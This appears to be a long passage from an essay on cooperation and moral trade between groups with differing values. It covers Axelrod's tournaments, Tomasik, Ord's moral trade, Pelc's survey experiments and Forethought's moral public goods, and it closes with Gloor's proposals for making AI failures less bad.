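Tomasik wrote that repeated prisoner's dilemmas tend to produce cooperation, and recommended Axelrod's book on the subject. The book's best-known evidence comes from two computer tournaments that Axelrod, a political scientist, organised around 1980. In the first, 14 programs and one that moved at random played each other in games of 200 rounds. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto won with tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod circulated the results, invited new entries and received 62 from six countries. Rapoport resubmitted tit for tat, and it won again.

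Tit for tat can't outscore the player it is facing, because it never defects more often than its opponent. It won by reaching good joint results with many partners. Axelrod's advice to people in a repeated dilemma was not to envy the other player's success, not to defect first, to return both cooperation and defection, and not to be too clever. Tomasik's rule is much the same. A group begins by helping, stops if the other side defects, and resumes when the other side becomes cooperative.

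Later work has supported reciprocity more than tit for tat. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, ran the second tournament 25,000 times with the surviving code. Tit for tat won 63% of the reruns and a more elaborate relative won 31%. But the field suited tit for tat, because the entrants knew the earlier results and many had written programs that would cooperate with it. Tit for tat lost its lead when each move had a 1% chance of coming out wrong, although it had still won when Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1% chance of misperception. When Knight and colleagues combined the original entries with 209 others, programs with strategies developed through training took most of the top places.

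Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, ran more than 45,000 tournaments among randomly selected groups from 195 strategies. Even in the type of tournament that suited it best, tit for tat typically finished about a third of the way down the field. Once the chance that a game would end after any given round reached about 10%, strategies that mostly defected did best. With the payoffs in these tournaments, two players who each answer a defection by defecting forever can sustain cooperation until that chance reaches 50%. But the 50% figure assumes that defectors always meet someone who retaliates, and in a mixed field many of their opponents don't retaliate.

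Mistakes also reduce cooperation at the fair. Suppose both clubs play tit for tat, and the Emacs club overlooks the work that the Vi club did on the refreshments. The Emacs club retaliates the next year, the Vi club retaliates the year after, and they keep taking turns. If such mistakes keep happening, however rarely, all four outcomes in the table become equally common in the long run. Each club then averages 8.75 and loses half of the gain from cooperating.

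The usual remedy is to forgive some defections. A formula by Per Molander, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the largest share of defections a player can forgive without making it worthwhile for others to be less generous than tit for tat. For the fair, that share is one in five. Tomasik's advice to stop helping groups that defect probably needs a similar allowance, because groups with different values can easily misread each other. For example, one side's ordinary campaigning may look like an attack to the other.

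### Reasons that depend on being seen

Retaliation works only if the other side notices the defection, and so does reputation, another of Tomasik's reasons. In Axelrod's basic model, players know how their partner has treated them but not how it has treated others. Reputation gives even groups that will meet only once a reason to cooperate. If the Vi club is about to disband, the Emacs club can cheat it without fear of retaliation, but the chess club at the next table may see what happened.

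Tomasik also appealed to norms. He argued that society would be better by each group's own standards if everyone helped others when it took little sacrifice, and that each defection weakens the habit for everyone. Since everybody in a prisoner's dilemma already knows that universal cooperation would be better, the argument depends on how much one group's example influences others. His evidence was the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which scores of formerly reluctant states joined in the 1980s and 1990s as membership came to seem the right thing to do. He also hoped that cooperation between groups would encourage peace between nations, but conceded that any one group's contribution would be tiny.

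Other reasons rest on human psychology. People feel grateful to those who have helped them, and they often return a favour even when they have nothing further to gain. Gratitude therefore helps when the repeated game no longer gives a reason to cooperate, such as at the last fair, when a calculating club would stop helping. It still works only if people know who helped them, and Tomasik warned against relying on it with people who tend to betray others. He added that most people learn as children to help when it requires little sacrifice.

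Only two of Tomasik's own reasons apply when nobody is watching. A utilitarian who cares about other people's preferences has some reason to respect them even in secret, especially if she thinks an unmet preference is bad even when its owner never finds out. He did not think this was enough, because animals and future generations vastly outnumber the people alive today.

The other is moral uncertainty. Someone with different genes and a different upbringing would have had different values, and anyone may change her mind after hearing new arguments. What other people believe is therefore some evidence of what she would believe on reflection. Tomasik thought this gave the case for cooperation only "some additional oomph", and the fair suggests he was right.

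Suppose an Emacs supporter thinks the Vi club is right with probability *q*, in which case a Vi signup is worth 1 and an Emacs signup −0.5. General work brings equal numbers of each, so an hour of it is worth 5 to her whatever *q* is. An hour at the booth is worth 15(1 − 1.5*q*), which falls below 5 only when *q* is above 44%. At lower values of *q*, moral uncertainty alone gives her no reason to leave the booth.

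### Cheating in secret

Most of the stronger reasons apply only when others can see how people behave, so Tomasik asked whether people may harm other value systems when nobody will find out. He answered no, mainly because being caught once could ruin a person's reputation and because deceivers can give themselves away without realising it.

In the fair example, whether cheating is worthwhile depends heavily on the chance of exposure. Suppose each year's fair counts for 90% as much as the previous year's, and a club gains 10 this year by pretending to help while working on its own booth. If the other club finds out and never helps again, the cheat loses 2.5 in every later year, a total of 22.5 after discounting. Cheating once is therefore worthwhile if the chance of exposure is below 44%. If exposure would also end cooperation with nine other groups on the same terms, the loss is 225, and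 cheating is worthwhile only if the chance is below about 4%. Cheats can easily mistake a 10% risk for a 2% one, so Tomasik's caution makes sense for a group with many partners. But some acts carry a much lower risk of exposure, such as an anonymous donation to a campaign against another group's project.

For such cases, Tomasik thought it best to be someone who really wants to help other value systems, though he admitted that there might be "a little bit of faith" in this. He pointed out that nearly everyone recognises some version of the idea, such as karma or the Golden Rule, and asked why it would be so widespread if it were a bad policy for social success. Its popularity is weak evidence, because people benefit when their neighbours believe in karma and so have reason to teach it whether or not it helps the believers. The temptation to cheat is widespread too, and Tomasik noted that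 people evolved selfish motives as well as altruistic ones.

A better argument is that a habit of never cheating protects people from their own misjudgements. Someone who cheats only when it is safe has to keep judging whether it is safe, and she has a motive to decide that it is. Avoiding these mistakes is worth missing a few safe gains for most people, though perhaps not for an unusually careful cheat who cares nothing for the people she harms.

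Tomasik called the rule against secret harm a weak ethical injunction, less strict than the rules against lying and stealing, because nobody can avoid acting against some people's interests. He allowed groups to stop cooperating, but thought they should not go out of their way to hide it.

### Where niceness fails

Tomasik conceded that the other side may cheat and get away with it. He still advised groups to begin with a cooperative gesture, because expecting defection can cause it. He also thought that governments and the media had made society more transparent, so people's inherited selfishness was now probably stronger than was good for them.

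He expected more trouble when many groups are involved. Axelrod analyzes players who meet in pairs, and lists in a note three ways in which larger groups differ. The harm from a defection spreads over many people, defectors may be anonymous, and no player has full control over another's rewards and punishments. If twenty clubs share the fair and one of them does no work, the others can't cancel the publicity for that club alone. A club that retaliates by doing less also hurts the clubs that did their share.

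Even two parties may find that cooperation isn't worth the effort, because they have to negotiate and then check that each concession is real. Tomasik thought checking was often easy with a business partner, whose favours are visible and would make little sense unless the partner expected something back. It is harder with a government, because the effects of a policy are diffuse and the government might have adopted it anyway. For small favours, the effort of checking can cancel out the gain.

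Tomasik's most striking example of failure was Barack Obama's attempts to compromise with the Republicans. He thought the Democrats repeatedly made concessions and got nothing in return, which is a poor strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. He concluded that a side whose niceness keeps failing has to go on the offensive, and that people with a popular position often do better to stand firm.

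Axelrod had used the US Senate as his typical example of cooperation. Senators traded votes and other favours, and members of Congress could expect to keep dealing with one another, because turnover had fallen from about 40% every two years in the early republic to 20% or less. So a long relationship is not enough for cooperation. One possible explanation is that two senators who trade votes can both gain, whereas in an election each party loses roughly what the other wins. The election is then like the fair when *h* is 1, where no amount of repetition makes cooperation worthwhile. If that is right, firmness could have spared the Democrats their concessions but would not have made the Republicans cooperate.

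### How nice to be

Tomasik thought that groups should simply maximise the total "pie" if they could make airtight bargains and pay each other in something both valued equally. Suppose that one side loses *C* by helping and the other gains *B*, which is larger. The side that gains can repay *C*, and the two can share the remaining *B* − *C*. At the fair, a club loses 10 by helping and the other gains 12.5, so a payment of 11.25 would leave each of them 1.25 better off.

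If the payment arrives only with probability *r*, the helper expects 11.25*r* for something that cost 10, so she should help only if *r* is above 89%. Even if she could claim the entire benefit as payment, *rB* would have to be greater than *C*. With a one in four chance of repayment, the benefit has to be more than four times the cost. This is a good reason to limit the rule to large benefits at small cost. It also explains why power matters, since a powerful group can do more in return.

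Tomasik could not set a precise threshold because he had no way to put a figure on *r*, which depends on the people involved, their expectations and norms, and any means of enforcement. Helpers may also get too little credit, because others assume that they value the cause for its own sake. This is in tension with his advice to become someone who really wants to help, since others may feel they owe a helper less the more sincere she seems. He thought that game-theoretic models could clarify parts of the problem, but that real interactions were too complicated to treat as a series of two-player games. He suggested looking at how people strike the balance in practice.

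*Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a later discussion of Oesterheld's proposal from the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers a similar low-effort rule. It calls the rule sensible for ordinary reasons but very vague, and adds that the gains would be far from maximal even if everyone followed it. Tomasik's own example supports this. At the fair, a club that helps loses 10 and the other club gains only 12.5, which is hardly a large benefit for a small sacrifice, so two clubs that followed his rule strictly might both stay at their booths.

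## 2015 onward: moral trade in philosophy and in experiments

Tomasik's rule of helping other groups when it takes little sacrifice doesn't specify how much each side should do for the other. Two people who know each other can settle that by making a deal. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015), published in the journal *Ethics*, brought such deals into academic philosophy. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because animals suffer in modern meat production. Her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to fight poverty in poor countries and doesn't think that animals matter morally. They agree that Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty and Paul will stop eating meat. Once a year they ask each other how they are keeping up, and either can end the deal at any time.

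Paul gives up a small convenience, and several hundred dollars a year go to a cause he cares about. Victoria used to give about $100 a year to such charities and would not have given 1% for their sake alone. But the deal roughly doubles what she achieves for animals.

Ord defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". A trade is pure if both parties think the result is morally better, as Victoria and Paul do. It is mixed if, for example, Victoria pays a stranger who doesn't care about animals to give up meat. Two charities that swap a car for a website redesign are not engaged in moral trade, because they could make the same swap if they agreed about everything.

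### Friends and factions

Ord plots each option on a graph by how good each party thinks it is, and marks the default, which is what the two will do without a deal. Tomasik had already drawn nearly the same graph, with the disagreement point as the default, and had also calculated which deal the parties should choose. Ord left that question to bargaining theory.

Ord does not cite Tomasik, although Tomasik's 2013 essay quoted Ord's 2008 remark about gun-control charities. Ord also presented the idea in a 2014 talk, *Moral trade*, at All Souls College, Oxford.

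If Victoria and Paul fail to agree, he goes on eating meat and she keeps her money, whereas one of Tomasik's factions may lose everything for good without an agreement. Paul's only power over Victoria is to decline her offer, but a faction's share depends on its chance of defeating the other. A friend who feels cheated can also end the deal after a year, while a faction that has already given up its planets cannot.

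Ord illustrates one-off deals with two people who plan to spend Sunday afternoon on separate projects, an arrangement each values at 10. If they work together on one project, its owner values the result at 20 and the other person at 8, so neither will join the other. Tossing a coin to choose the project gives each an expected 14. They could also choose one project outright and have its owner move some of her charitable donations to a charity that the other prefers. If she loses 5 from this and he gains 10, they end up with 15 and 18. Both do better than with the toss because he gains more from the donations than she loses.

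### Would he have done it anyway?

Ord thought that lack of trust was the main practical obstacle. Part of the problem is that Victoria has to know whether Paul is keeping the deal. He can't eat all his meals in front of her, but they could each put money in escrow and forfeit it if they cheat. If Paul deposits $2,000 and Victoria has a one in ten chance of discovering a lapse, cheating has an expected cost of $200. People who can inspect each other's receipts every year are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so they also have the same reasons to cooperate as the two text-editor clubs.

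Consequentialists judge actions only by their results. Ord points out that under most forms of consequentialism, they should break a deal if nobody can enforce it and breaking it would not harm their reputation. This makes them riskier partners than people who think breaking a promise is wrong in itself. It also supports Tomasik's rule against cheating in secret, since a utilitarian who wants to trade needs others to believe that she follows such a rule.

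The harder problem is what Ord calls counterfactual trust. Victoria gains nothing from the deal if Paul would have given up meat anyway. Escrow cannot settle whether he would have, and Paul himself may not know. If he would have had a one in ten chance each year of becoming a permanent vegetarian without the deal, then after five years there is a 41% chance that Victoria is keeping her side of the deal in return for something he would be doing anyway. Ord therefore expected moral trade to work best over short periods, between people who trust each other's honest judgment.

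Other donors can cause a similar problem. The blogger Jeff Kaufman, in *Counterfactual Trust*, notes that each gift to a charity brings it slightly closer to needing no more money. If other funders keep track of this, they may give less to that charity and more to something else. Kaufman doesn't mind this when the other funders share his values, but a compromise charity may have supporters with very different views. Rebecca, who opposes gun control, might redirect $1,000 to Oxfam, only for another Oxfam donor to move $300 to a campaign for gun control. Kaufman had also written about accepting donations as payment, on the condition that the organisation would not otherwise get the money.

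Offers to trade can also change how people behave. Ord imagines someone who starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He doubts that this could make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they thought the offers did more harm than good. This is a fair answer for offers of payment, but it does not cover threats, which people can make without waiting for an offer.

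### Donations that cancel out

In his article, Ord turns the 2008 proposal about gun-control charities into a story about two colleagues. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to fight a gun-control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to support it. They agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead.

Tomasik had guessed that such deals are rare partly because each side thinks its own donations achieve more. Ord shows that this matters less than one might expect. Suppose that Rebecca thinks a dollar for her side does *k* times as much as a dollar for Christopher's. The two planned donations are then worth 1,000(1 − 1/*k*) dollars to her side. If she values a dollar for Oxfam at a fraction *a* of a dollar for gun rights, she should accept when

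2,000*a* > 1,000(1 − 1/*k*).

In Ord's example, *k* is 2 and *a* has to be more than one quarter. Even if she thinks Christopher's money would achieve nothing, *a* only has to be more than one half, because the deal also sends his $1,000 to Oxfam. So overconfidence alone can't explain why donors don't cancel their gifts. They must also care much more about the disputed cause than about any charity that both sides like, or distrust each other, or never have the chance to make a deal.

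American voters have tried a similar trade with votes. In 2000, a supporter of Ralph Nader in a closely contested state could agree to vote for Al Gore, while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. This gave Gore a vote where it might decide the election and kept Nader's national total the same, which mattered because he needed 5% of the national vote to qualify for federal funding. Websites such as Nader Trader and VotePair let thousands of people post offers in 2000 and 2004. Several sites closed for fear of prosecution, but a federal appeals court later ruled in favour of vote swapping. Because ballots are secret, the traders had to trust each other to vote as agreed.

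A site called Repledge came closest to carrying out the donation proposal. Eric Zolt, a tax law professor at UCLA, set it up before the 2012 presidential election. Users would pledge money to the Democrats or the Republicans and name an alternative charity. If Democrats pledged $1 million and Republicans $800,000, the site would send $1.6 million to the charities and the remaining $200,000 to the Democrats.

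Repledge never carried out a trade, and sources disagree about why. Ord reports that the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on Zolt's request for advice, and he presumes that legal doubts stopped the project. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc writes that the commission eventually approved it, and that Zolt ran out of money. Zolt had estimated the cost at about $2 million, mostly for a system to take credit card payments. Lack of money seems the more likely explanation, because Ord was guessing and Pelc had the founder's estimate. Either way, nobody learned whether donors would have used the site.

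Ord saw no legal obstacle to a similar site for causes that do not involve election contributions. Donors could name their own exchange rate, for instance by offering to cancel each dollar against 80 cents from the other side. He advised starting with one-to-one exchanges because they are simpler.

Trade between organisations has a better record. In 1987 Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, in return for protected areas in the Amazon. Pelc counts this as moral trade and notes that more than 140 similar swaps have followed. These swaps resemble Tomasik's bargains more closely than Victoria's deal with Paul does, because the parties are institutions with unequal resources. But Bolivia gained financially and did not have to accept anything it thought wrong, so the swaps provide little evidence about trade between groups with directly opposed aims.

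### Would Democrats and Republicans accept?

In an early draft of *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc tested the donation proposal on a combined sample of about 4,300 Americans. He presented the draft in the GRIPE seminar series in January 2025.

Pelc recruited 2,244 participants for the first experiment, matching quotas for party, sex and age. Each imagined having $100 for a political cause and meeting Taylor, who planned to give $100 to the opposing cause. A friend suggested that they both give the money instead to a children's hospital, an animal shelter or a conservation group, whichever the participant chose. Pelc picked these charities because opinions on their causes had little to do with party. He randomly assigned some participants to a deal over party donations and others to a deal over donations for and against abortion rights. Before that, half read a short explanation of how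 members of Congress trade votes, and the rest read about how a bill becomes law.

The deal over party donations appealed to 86% of participants, and the deal over abortion to 73%. Pelc also asked participants for the main reason they might hesitate.

| Main concern | Party donations | Abortion donations |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| My side's organisations are more effective | 12% | 14% |
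| People should not make deals over political or moral beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
| None of these | 43% | 34% |

Practical worries mattered more than moral ones overall, as Pelc concluded. But the two practical concerns were about equally common for both issues, at 39% and 37%, while the two moral objections were more common for abortion, at 29% compared with 18%. The moral objections therefore probably explain most of the extra resistance to the abortion deal.

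The passage about Congress made people less willing to accept a moral trade, especially those who judge actions more by rules than by results. Pelc had expected it to make such trades seem normal. Participants may dislike what Congress does, or the comparison may have reminded them that they were bargaining over principles. Earlier research on sacred values makes the second explanation plausible.

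In the second experiment, Pelc tried to make the deal less attractive. He ran it from 1 to 4 November 2024, just before the presidential election, with 2,139 Democrats and Republicans. The alternative cause was public parks, and the other donor, Alex, was either a moderate or a strongly committed supporter of the opposing party. Even so, 83% accepted, including 88% of moderate partisans and 78% of strong ones. How committed Alex was to the party made almost no difference.

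Pelc had predicted that strong partisans would be less willing to make the deal, because they would have to give up more, and that a committed opponent would make it more attractive. His own formula suggests a simpler explanation for both results. Let *γ* be the value to a Democrat of a dollar for her party and *α* the value of a dollar for parks. A dollar for the Republicans counts as −*γ*. If both donors give to their parties, she gets 100*γ* − 100*γ* = 0. If both keep the deal, she gets 200*α*, however partisan she or Alex is.

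What her partisanship changes is how much she loses if Alex cheats. She then gets 100*α* − 100*γ*. If he keeps his word with probability *q*, she does better to accept and keep hers only when

*q* > (*γ* − *α*)/(*γ* + *α*).

If she values a dollar for her party twice as much as a dollar for parks, she needs to be about 33% sure that he will keep his side of the deal, and if she values it nine times as much, she needs to be 80% sure. Strong partisans may therefore want much the same deal as moderates but need more trust to accept it. This fits Pelc's remark that doubts about the other side's credibility were most prominent among people with strong views.

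The high acceptance may not mean that many people would really trade. The money was imaginary, and many participants might have preferred a children's hospital to a political party even without a deal. Pelc did not give them the option of donating to the hospital regardless of what Taylor did, so his figures don't distinguish people who wanted to trade from people who simply preferred the hospital. This is Ord's problem of counterfactual trust, because someone who would never have given to the Republicans has nothing to offer a Democrat in a trade.

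Pelc also tested whether a deal reduces hostility. Half the participants in the second experiment answered questions about the other party before considering the deal, and half answered them after learning that the other party had agreed. The second group was slightly more tolerant and more willing to work with someone like Alex, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the abstract of a later version, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, however, Pelc suggests that moral trade may reduce polarization by fostering tolerance. The abstract describes the same two experiments and gives no figures for this effect, so the earlier null result is still a reason for caution. He presented the later version at Nuffield College, Oxford, in February 2026.

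The surveys are mildly encouraging for Tomasik's theory. They suggest that most people don't refuse on principle to make deals with opponents, even over abortion. They can't show that factions would keep an agreement, because nobody in the experiments had a chance to cheat or lose anything. Also, the leaders of a fight for control of the future will probably resemble Pelc's strong partisans more than his moderates.

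Polarization also makes moral trade harder. Rebecca and Christopher need a cause that both like, such as Oxfam. Pelc argues that such causes become rarer as opinions on more issues line up with party. In terms of Tomasik's vectors, the two sides lose the axes on which they agree or on which one of them is indifferent.

### Goods that many people value a little

If two traders each own a galaxy and each cares in proportion to the amount of matter devoted to her aims, trade can at most double what each has. In the best case, each gets nearly everything she wants from both galaxies. To gain a hundredfold, a trader would need a hundred partners and a use of matter that was nearly ideal for all of them.

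Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* considers trades that can exceed this limit. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. The term comes from Paul Christiano, whom Tomasik acknowledged as an influence. The economist Milton Friedman had already described the problem of funding such goods in 1962, when he wrote that he benefited equally from the relief of poverty whoever paid for it, and that people might be willing to contribute only if everyone else did.

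In Forethought's example, a million people own a galaxy each. They can fill their galaxies with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of her own simulations at 1,000 units and a galaxy of the shared good at one unit. Acting alone, she fills her galaxy with simulations and gets 1,000 units. If all million people choose the shared good instead, she gets 1,000,000 units.

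A second example shows how the result depends on coordination. Ten billion people have $100 trillion between them and value their own simulations five billion times as much as the shared good. They also want some ordinary comforts, with diminishing returns.

| Who decides | Ordinary comforts | Simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | nothing |
| Ten billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | nothing |
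| Ten billion people, together | $1 trillion | nothing | $99 trillion |

When everyone acts together, each dollar that a person contributes brings ten billion dollars to the shared good. This outweighs her strong preference for simulations, but it would not if there were fewer than five billion people.

Each person would do better still if the others paid and she kept her money. Forethought had hoped that superintelligent AI would make voluntary contracts possible, but found free-riding surprisingly hard to prevent. Someone could even alter her own values so that she no longer wanted the shared good and had no reason to contribute. Forethought therefore puts most hope in wide distribution of power combined with a government that can tax people for goods they vote for. (It also considers the evidential cooperation that grew out of Oesterheld's proposal, which would remove the incentive to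 free-ride.)

The result depends on what people want. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to charity, regardless of how much good each dollar does. If people in the future do the same, coordination will not increase what they spend on shared goods. If people want only a limited amount for themselves, a dictator may spend more on shared goods than a large coordinated population would, because the dictator has only one person's wants to satisfy first.

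This kind of trade could help suffering reducers because most people care at least a little about suffering. Suppose that each of the million galaxy owners could switch to painless algorithms by giving up 1% of her galaxy's output, but would give up only a thousandth of 1% to prevent the suffering in any one galaxy. No owner would switch alone. If all of them switch, each loses 1% and the suffering in all million galaxies is prevented, which she values at ten times her galaxy's whole output. Any agreement among more than a thousand owners would be worthwhile, even if none of them held a suffering-focused view. The suffering reducers would not have to give up stars and planets in exchange, as they do in Tomasik's market.

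The same mechanism could fund things that suffering reducers hate. Forethought mentions excessive punishment of wrongdoers as a possible shared goal. People may also prefer to cooperate with a smaller group. A nationalist who values her nation's benefit a hundred times as much as the universal good does better by cooperating with a billion compatriots than with all ten billion people.

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Forethought asks more generally when trade would achieve most of the value possible according to a given moral view. The outlook is good for views on which value has an upper limit that a modest share of resources can nearly reach, provided that bad things do not weigh much more than good ones. It is poor for views on which bad things weigh heavily, because of threats. It is also poor for views on which value grows without limit as resources increase, unless their aims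 are compatible with other people's.

Suffering-focused views are compatible with many other values but vulnerable to threats. If painless methods work almost as well as those that cause suffering, trade could in principle prevent most of the suffering that a strict negative utilitarian fears and still leave other people nearly all the matter in the universe. But she places no positive value on flourishing civilisations, which might compensate other people for the occasional threat that is carried out. Forethought adds that coordination may make threats easier, because others can threaten a goal that the whole group shares.

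## 2015 to 2016: advocating suffering-focused ethics while cooperating

Suffering reducers get better terms in any trade when more people share their view, so they have reason to win converts as well as make deals. This leaves their rivals worse off. In the earlier bargain over wildlife, raising the welfarists' chance of winning from 20% to 50% increases their score under Nash's solution from 33.3 to 60.8 and reduces the ecologists' from 88.9 to 63.1. Ecologists may therefore question why they should cooperate with people who are trying to convert their allies.

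FRI wanted to raise awareness of suffering-focused ethics and to spread the idea that different value systems gain by working together. Gloor (2016) listed both in *Suffering-focused AI safety* as ways to influence what an advanced AI would do.

### When persuasion is a service

Tomasik had tried to reconcile advocacy with cooperation in 2013. He argued, as in his example of the campaigner against the death penalty, that persuasion benefits people if they accept the method as legitimate, and otherwise only moves power from one camp to another. By the same test, opposed lobby groups that both rely on manipulation would both gain by moving some of their spending to a cause they agree on, but if both improve the public debate, they may do better to carry on, even if neither gains an advantage.

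People sometimes have good reason not to want to be persuaded. Tomasik used the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he knows he would then kill them. Farmer Joe, the believer in slavery, takes the same attitude to every argument against his view, so even a sound argument harms him by his current values. Tomasik suggested that people could give Joe something he wants, such as a couple of extra shirts, in return for letting them persuade him. Joe might do well to accept, because his side has so little chance of winning.

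The test covers only the speaker and the hearer. If an open-minded ecologist hears a fair argument and becomes a welfarist, she may be glad, but the other ecologists have lost an ally. They benefit overall only if they value open debate enough to make up for the loss, or expect to win as many arguments as they lose. Tomasik thought many factions welcomed open debate, but he did not show that they valued it that much.

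He had a stronger case for preferring argument to action when people disagree. If one person thinks an action is good and another thinks it equally bad, carrying it out helps one as much as it hurts the other, whereas a discussion may benefit both. He also conceded that persuasion might be a worse use of resources than promoting compromise, which more clearly benefits everyone.

### Spreading values or preventing extinction

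Tomasik argued in *Values Spreading Is Often More Important than Extinction Risk* that changing people's values could do more for the far future than preventing extinction. For example, if extinction is worth 0, an ordinary future 1 and the best possible future 10, then shifting one percentage point of probability from extinction to an ordinary future adds 0.01 to the expected value, while shifting one point from an ordinary future to the best one adds 0.09.

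Moving that percentage point is the difficult part. Tomasik thought rare values were easier to spread, because a view with a thousand supporters needs only ten recruits to grow by 1%, while a view with a million needs ten thousand. But if influence depends on the number of supporters, ten recruits add the same tiny amount of influence to either view. A rare view has an advantage only if its recruits are easier to find or unusually influential, as AI researchers might be.

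Paul Christiano was much more sceptical of advocacy. He estimated that convincing another 10% of the world, more than 700 million people, to share his values would increase the value of the future by less than 1%. On that estimate, it would do no more good than reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point. He also saw advocacy as a way of competing with other people's values, whereas most value systems favour preventing extinction. Advocacy is also less urgent if people will have centuries to discuss their values, but they may not have that time if, as Gloor feared, the first superintelligent AI preserves whatever goals it starts with.

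A strict negative utilitarian gives the ordinary future a negative value, so she gains nothing by making it more likely. This is why Tomasik's note of July 2015, which withdrew his support for reducing most extinction risks, recommended promoting suffering-focused views instead. The advice makes sense by her standards, but it steers her towards the kind of work that others are most likely to see as competition. (In 2017 Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, gave a separate reason not to pull a civilisation's values one's own way.)

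### Four intuitions for people who disagree

In August 2016 FRI published Gloor's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), an article for readers who did not already share its view. The current text dates from August 2019. It presents four intuitions, any of which could lead someone to give suffering priority, and thought experiments that readers can try.

A traveller can either fly to an empty planet and create a million happy beings, or fly to a planet where a thousand beings live in misery and give them the means to live happily. Many people would help the thousand. That might only show that they care more about existing beings, but Gloor adds that most people would rather let a thousand happy beings become miserable than keep them happy by creating a million new miserable ones. So people seem to care about the misery of beings who don't exist yet, even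 if they care less about creating new happiness.

Another choice is between a painless death now and a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss in a virtual world. Gloor admits that some people would choose the bliss, but he doubts that they can apply the same trade-off to others. Someone on a beach may think a swim is worth a painful walk over hot sand. It is much less obvious that a computer should create some painful "hot-sand moments" and many happy swimming moments as unconnected experiences, because whoever feels the pain never gets to swim.

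To illustrate the third intuition, that happiness is the absence of suffering, he imagines a thousand contented Buddhist monks in a temple that will collapse in ten minutes. Nobody can save them, but a harmless drug could fill their last minutes with euphoria. Giving them the drug seems kind but not important, while turning mild suffering into agony would obviously matter a great deal. In a note he concedes that people might object more if the monks already felt euphoric and someone took the feeling away, though he thinks the intuition survives.

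The last intuition, that goods other than preventing suffering have diminishing returns, matters most for bargaining. Gloor compares ten billion perfectly happy people with a population a billion times larger, whose lives are worth living but include some strong suffering. He expects most people to prefer the smaller population. But he thinks most people would consider each additional miserable life just as bad, however many there already were. If he is right, most people could get nearly all the happiness they want from a small part of the universe, and would have a lot to offer suffering reducers in a trade. Gloor cites no surveys showing that people think this way.

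The article passes Tomasik's test fairly easily, since it argues openly and readers can reject any of the intuitions. It also says they can still value other things, and it commits the institute to non-violent, cooperative activism. The conflict with people who want to fill the universe with happy beings remains, because they would still lose influence if the article succeeded.

### The offer on space colonisation

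Tomasik's essay on being nice to other value systems, which the Center on Long-Term Risk hosts, ends by proposing a compromise with people who want to colonise space. Suffering reducers would accept that ambition as long as its supporters worked harder to reduce the suffering that colonisation would cause. The supporters would concentrate on making colonisation humane and well governed instead of making it more likely.

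Suppose colonisation has a 50% chance of happening if nobody campaigns about it. Supporters could add 3 percentage points by campaigning and suffering reducers could subtract 1, which would make it 52%. If both sides spend the effort on safeguards instead, the chance returns to 50%. Suffering reducers benefit because colonisation becomes both less likely and less bad. Supporters lose 2 percentage points, so they gain overall only if safeguards make a colonised future more than 4% more valuable to them.

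The supporters might prefer to keep campaigning and only add some safeguards. If suffering reducers then drop their opposition, the chance of colonisation rises from 52% to 53%. Suffering reducers should accept this only if the safeguards prevent at least 2% of the suffering, which seems a modest requirement. But the supporters gain only one percentage point from the deal. A small movement that could barely delay colonisation has little to offer them, and has to hope that they want safeguards anyway.

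If the supporters want them anyway, suffering reducers face Ord's problem of counterfactual trust, because they may be giving up their opposition in return for something that would have happened without a deal. No one can agree to a deal on behalf of everyone who wants to settle space, either. Suffering reducers also have to keep their side first, by giving up their opposition now, though nobody will know for a very long time whether the colonies are humane.

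Tomasik did not say what would make supporters of colonisation keep their side of the exchange, and in 2013 he had written only that he hoped for safeguards in return. Suffering reducers can resume their opposition if others ignore their concerns, but once the first self-replicating probes leave Earth, they have no way to retaliate. The exchange would be safer if the supporters built safeguards into laws and into the probes while opposition could still cause them trouble.

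### Avoiding the worst outcomes first

Gloor hoped that AI safety would offer easier common ground. He thought that a utopian outcome required the right people to build the first superintelligence, know how to give it values, describe those values correctly and avoid many unforeseen failures. If each of these four conditions had an independent 80% chance of being met, all four would be met only 41% of the time. Since other researchers were already working towards the best outcome, he wanted some people to work on making the failures less terrible. Tomasik had given him the central idea.

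AI failures could differ enormously in how much suffering they cause. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would not aim to create sentient beings, although some of its robot workers or the beings in its simulations might suffer. An AI with almost the right values could be worse. If its makers told it to fill the universe with human-like beings in good conditions, but described the conditions wrongly, it might create as many miserable beings as it could. Gloor therefore wanted researchers to start with the problems most likely to lead to such near misses.

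He also took up Shulman's suggestion about AIs that are easy to satisfy. A "paperclip protector" wants only to keep one paperclip safe. It can spend the rest of the universe's resources on research and defence, which may involve suffering, whereas a paperclip maximiser would rather turn most of them into paperclips. Gloor noted that the protector might be easier to compromise with, and it would be an excellent partner in the bargains that Shulman and Tomasik described. If nobody bargains with it, it could be more dangerous to suffering reducers than a maximiser.

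Some of his proposals would limit the damage if control of an AI failed. Researchers could give an AI a simple backup goal that takes over if its main goal fails safety checks. They could also test early systems on "dummy goals", which are easy to program and useful for measuring progress. These goals would lead to a tolerable outcome if a system unexpectedly became superintelligent. He warned that none of this work should speed up AI development.

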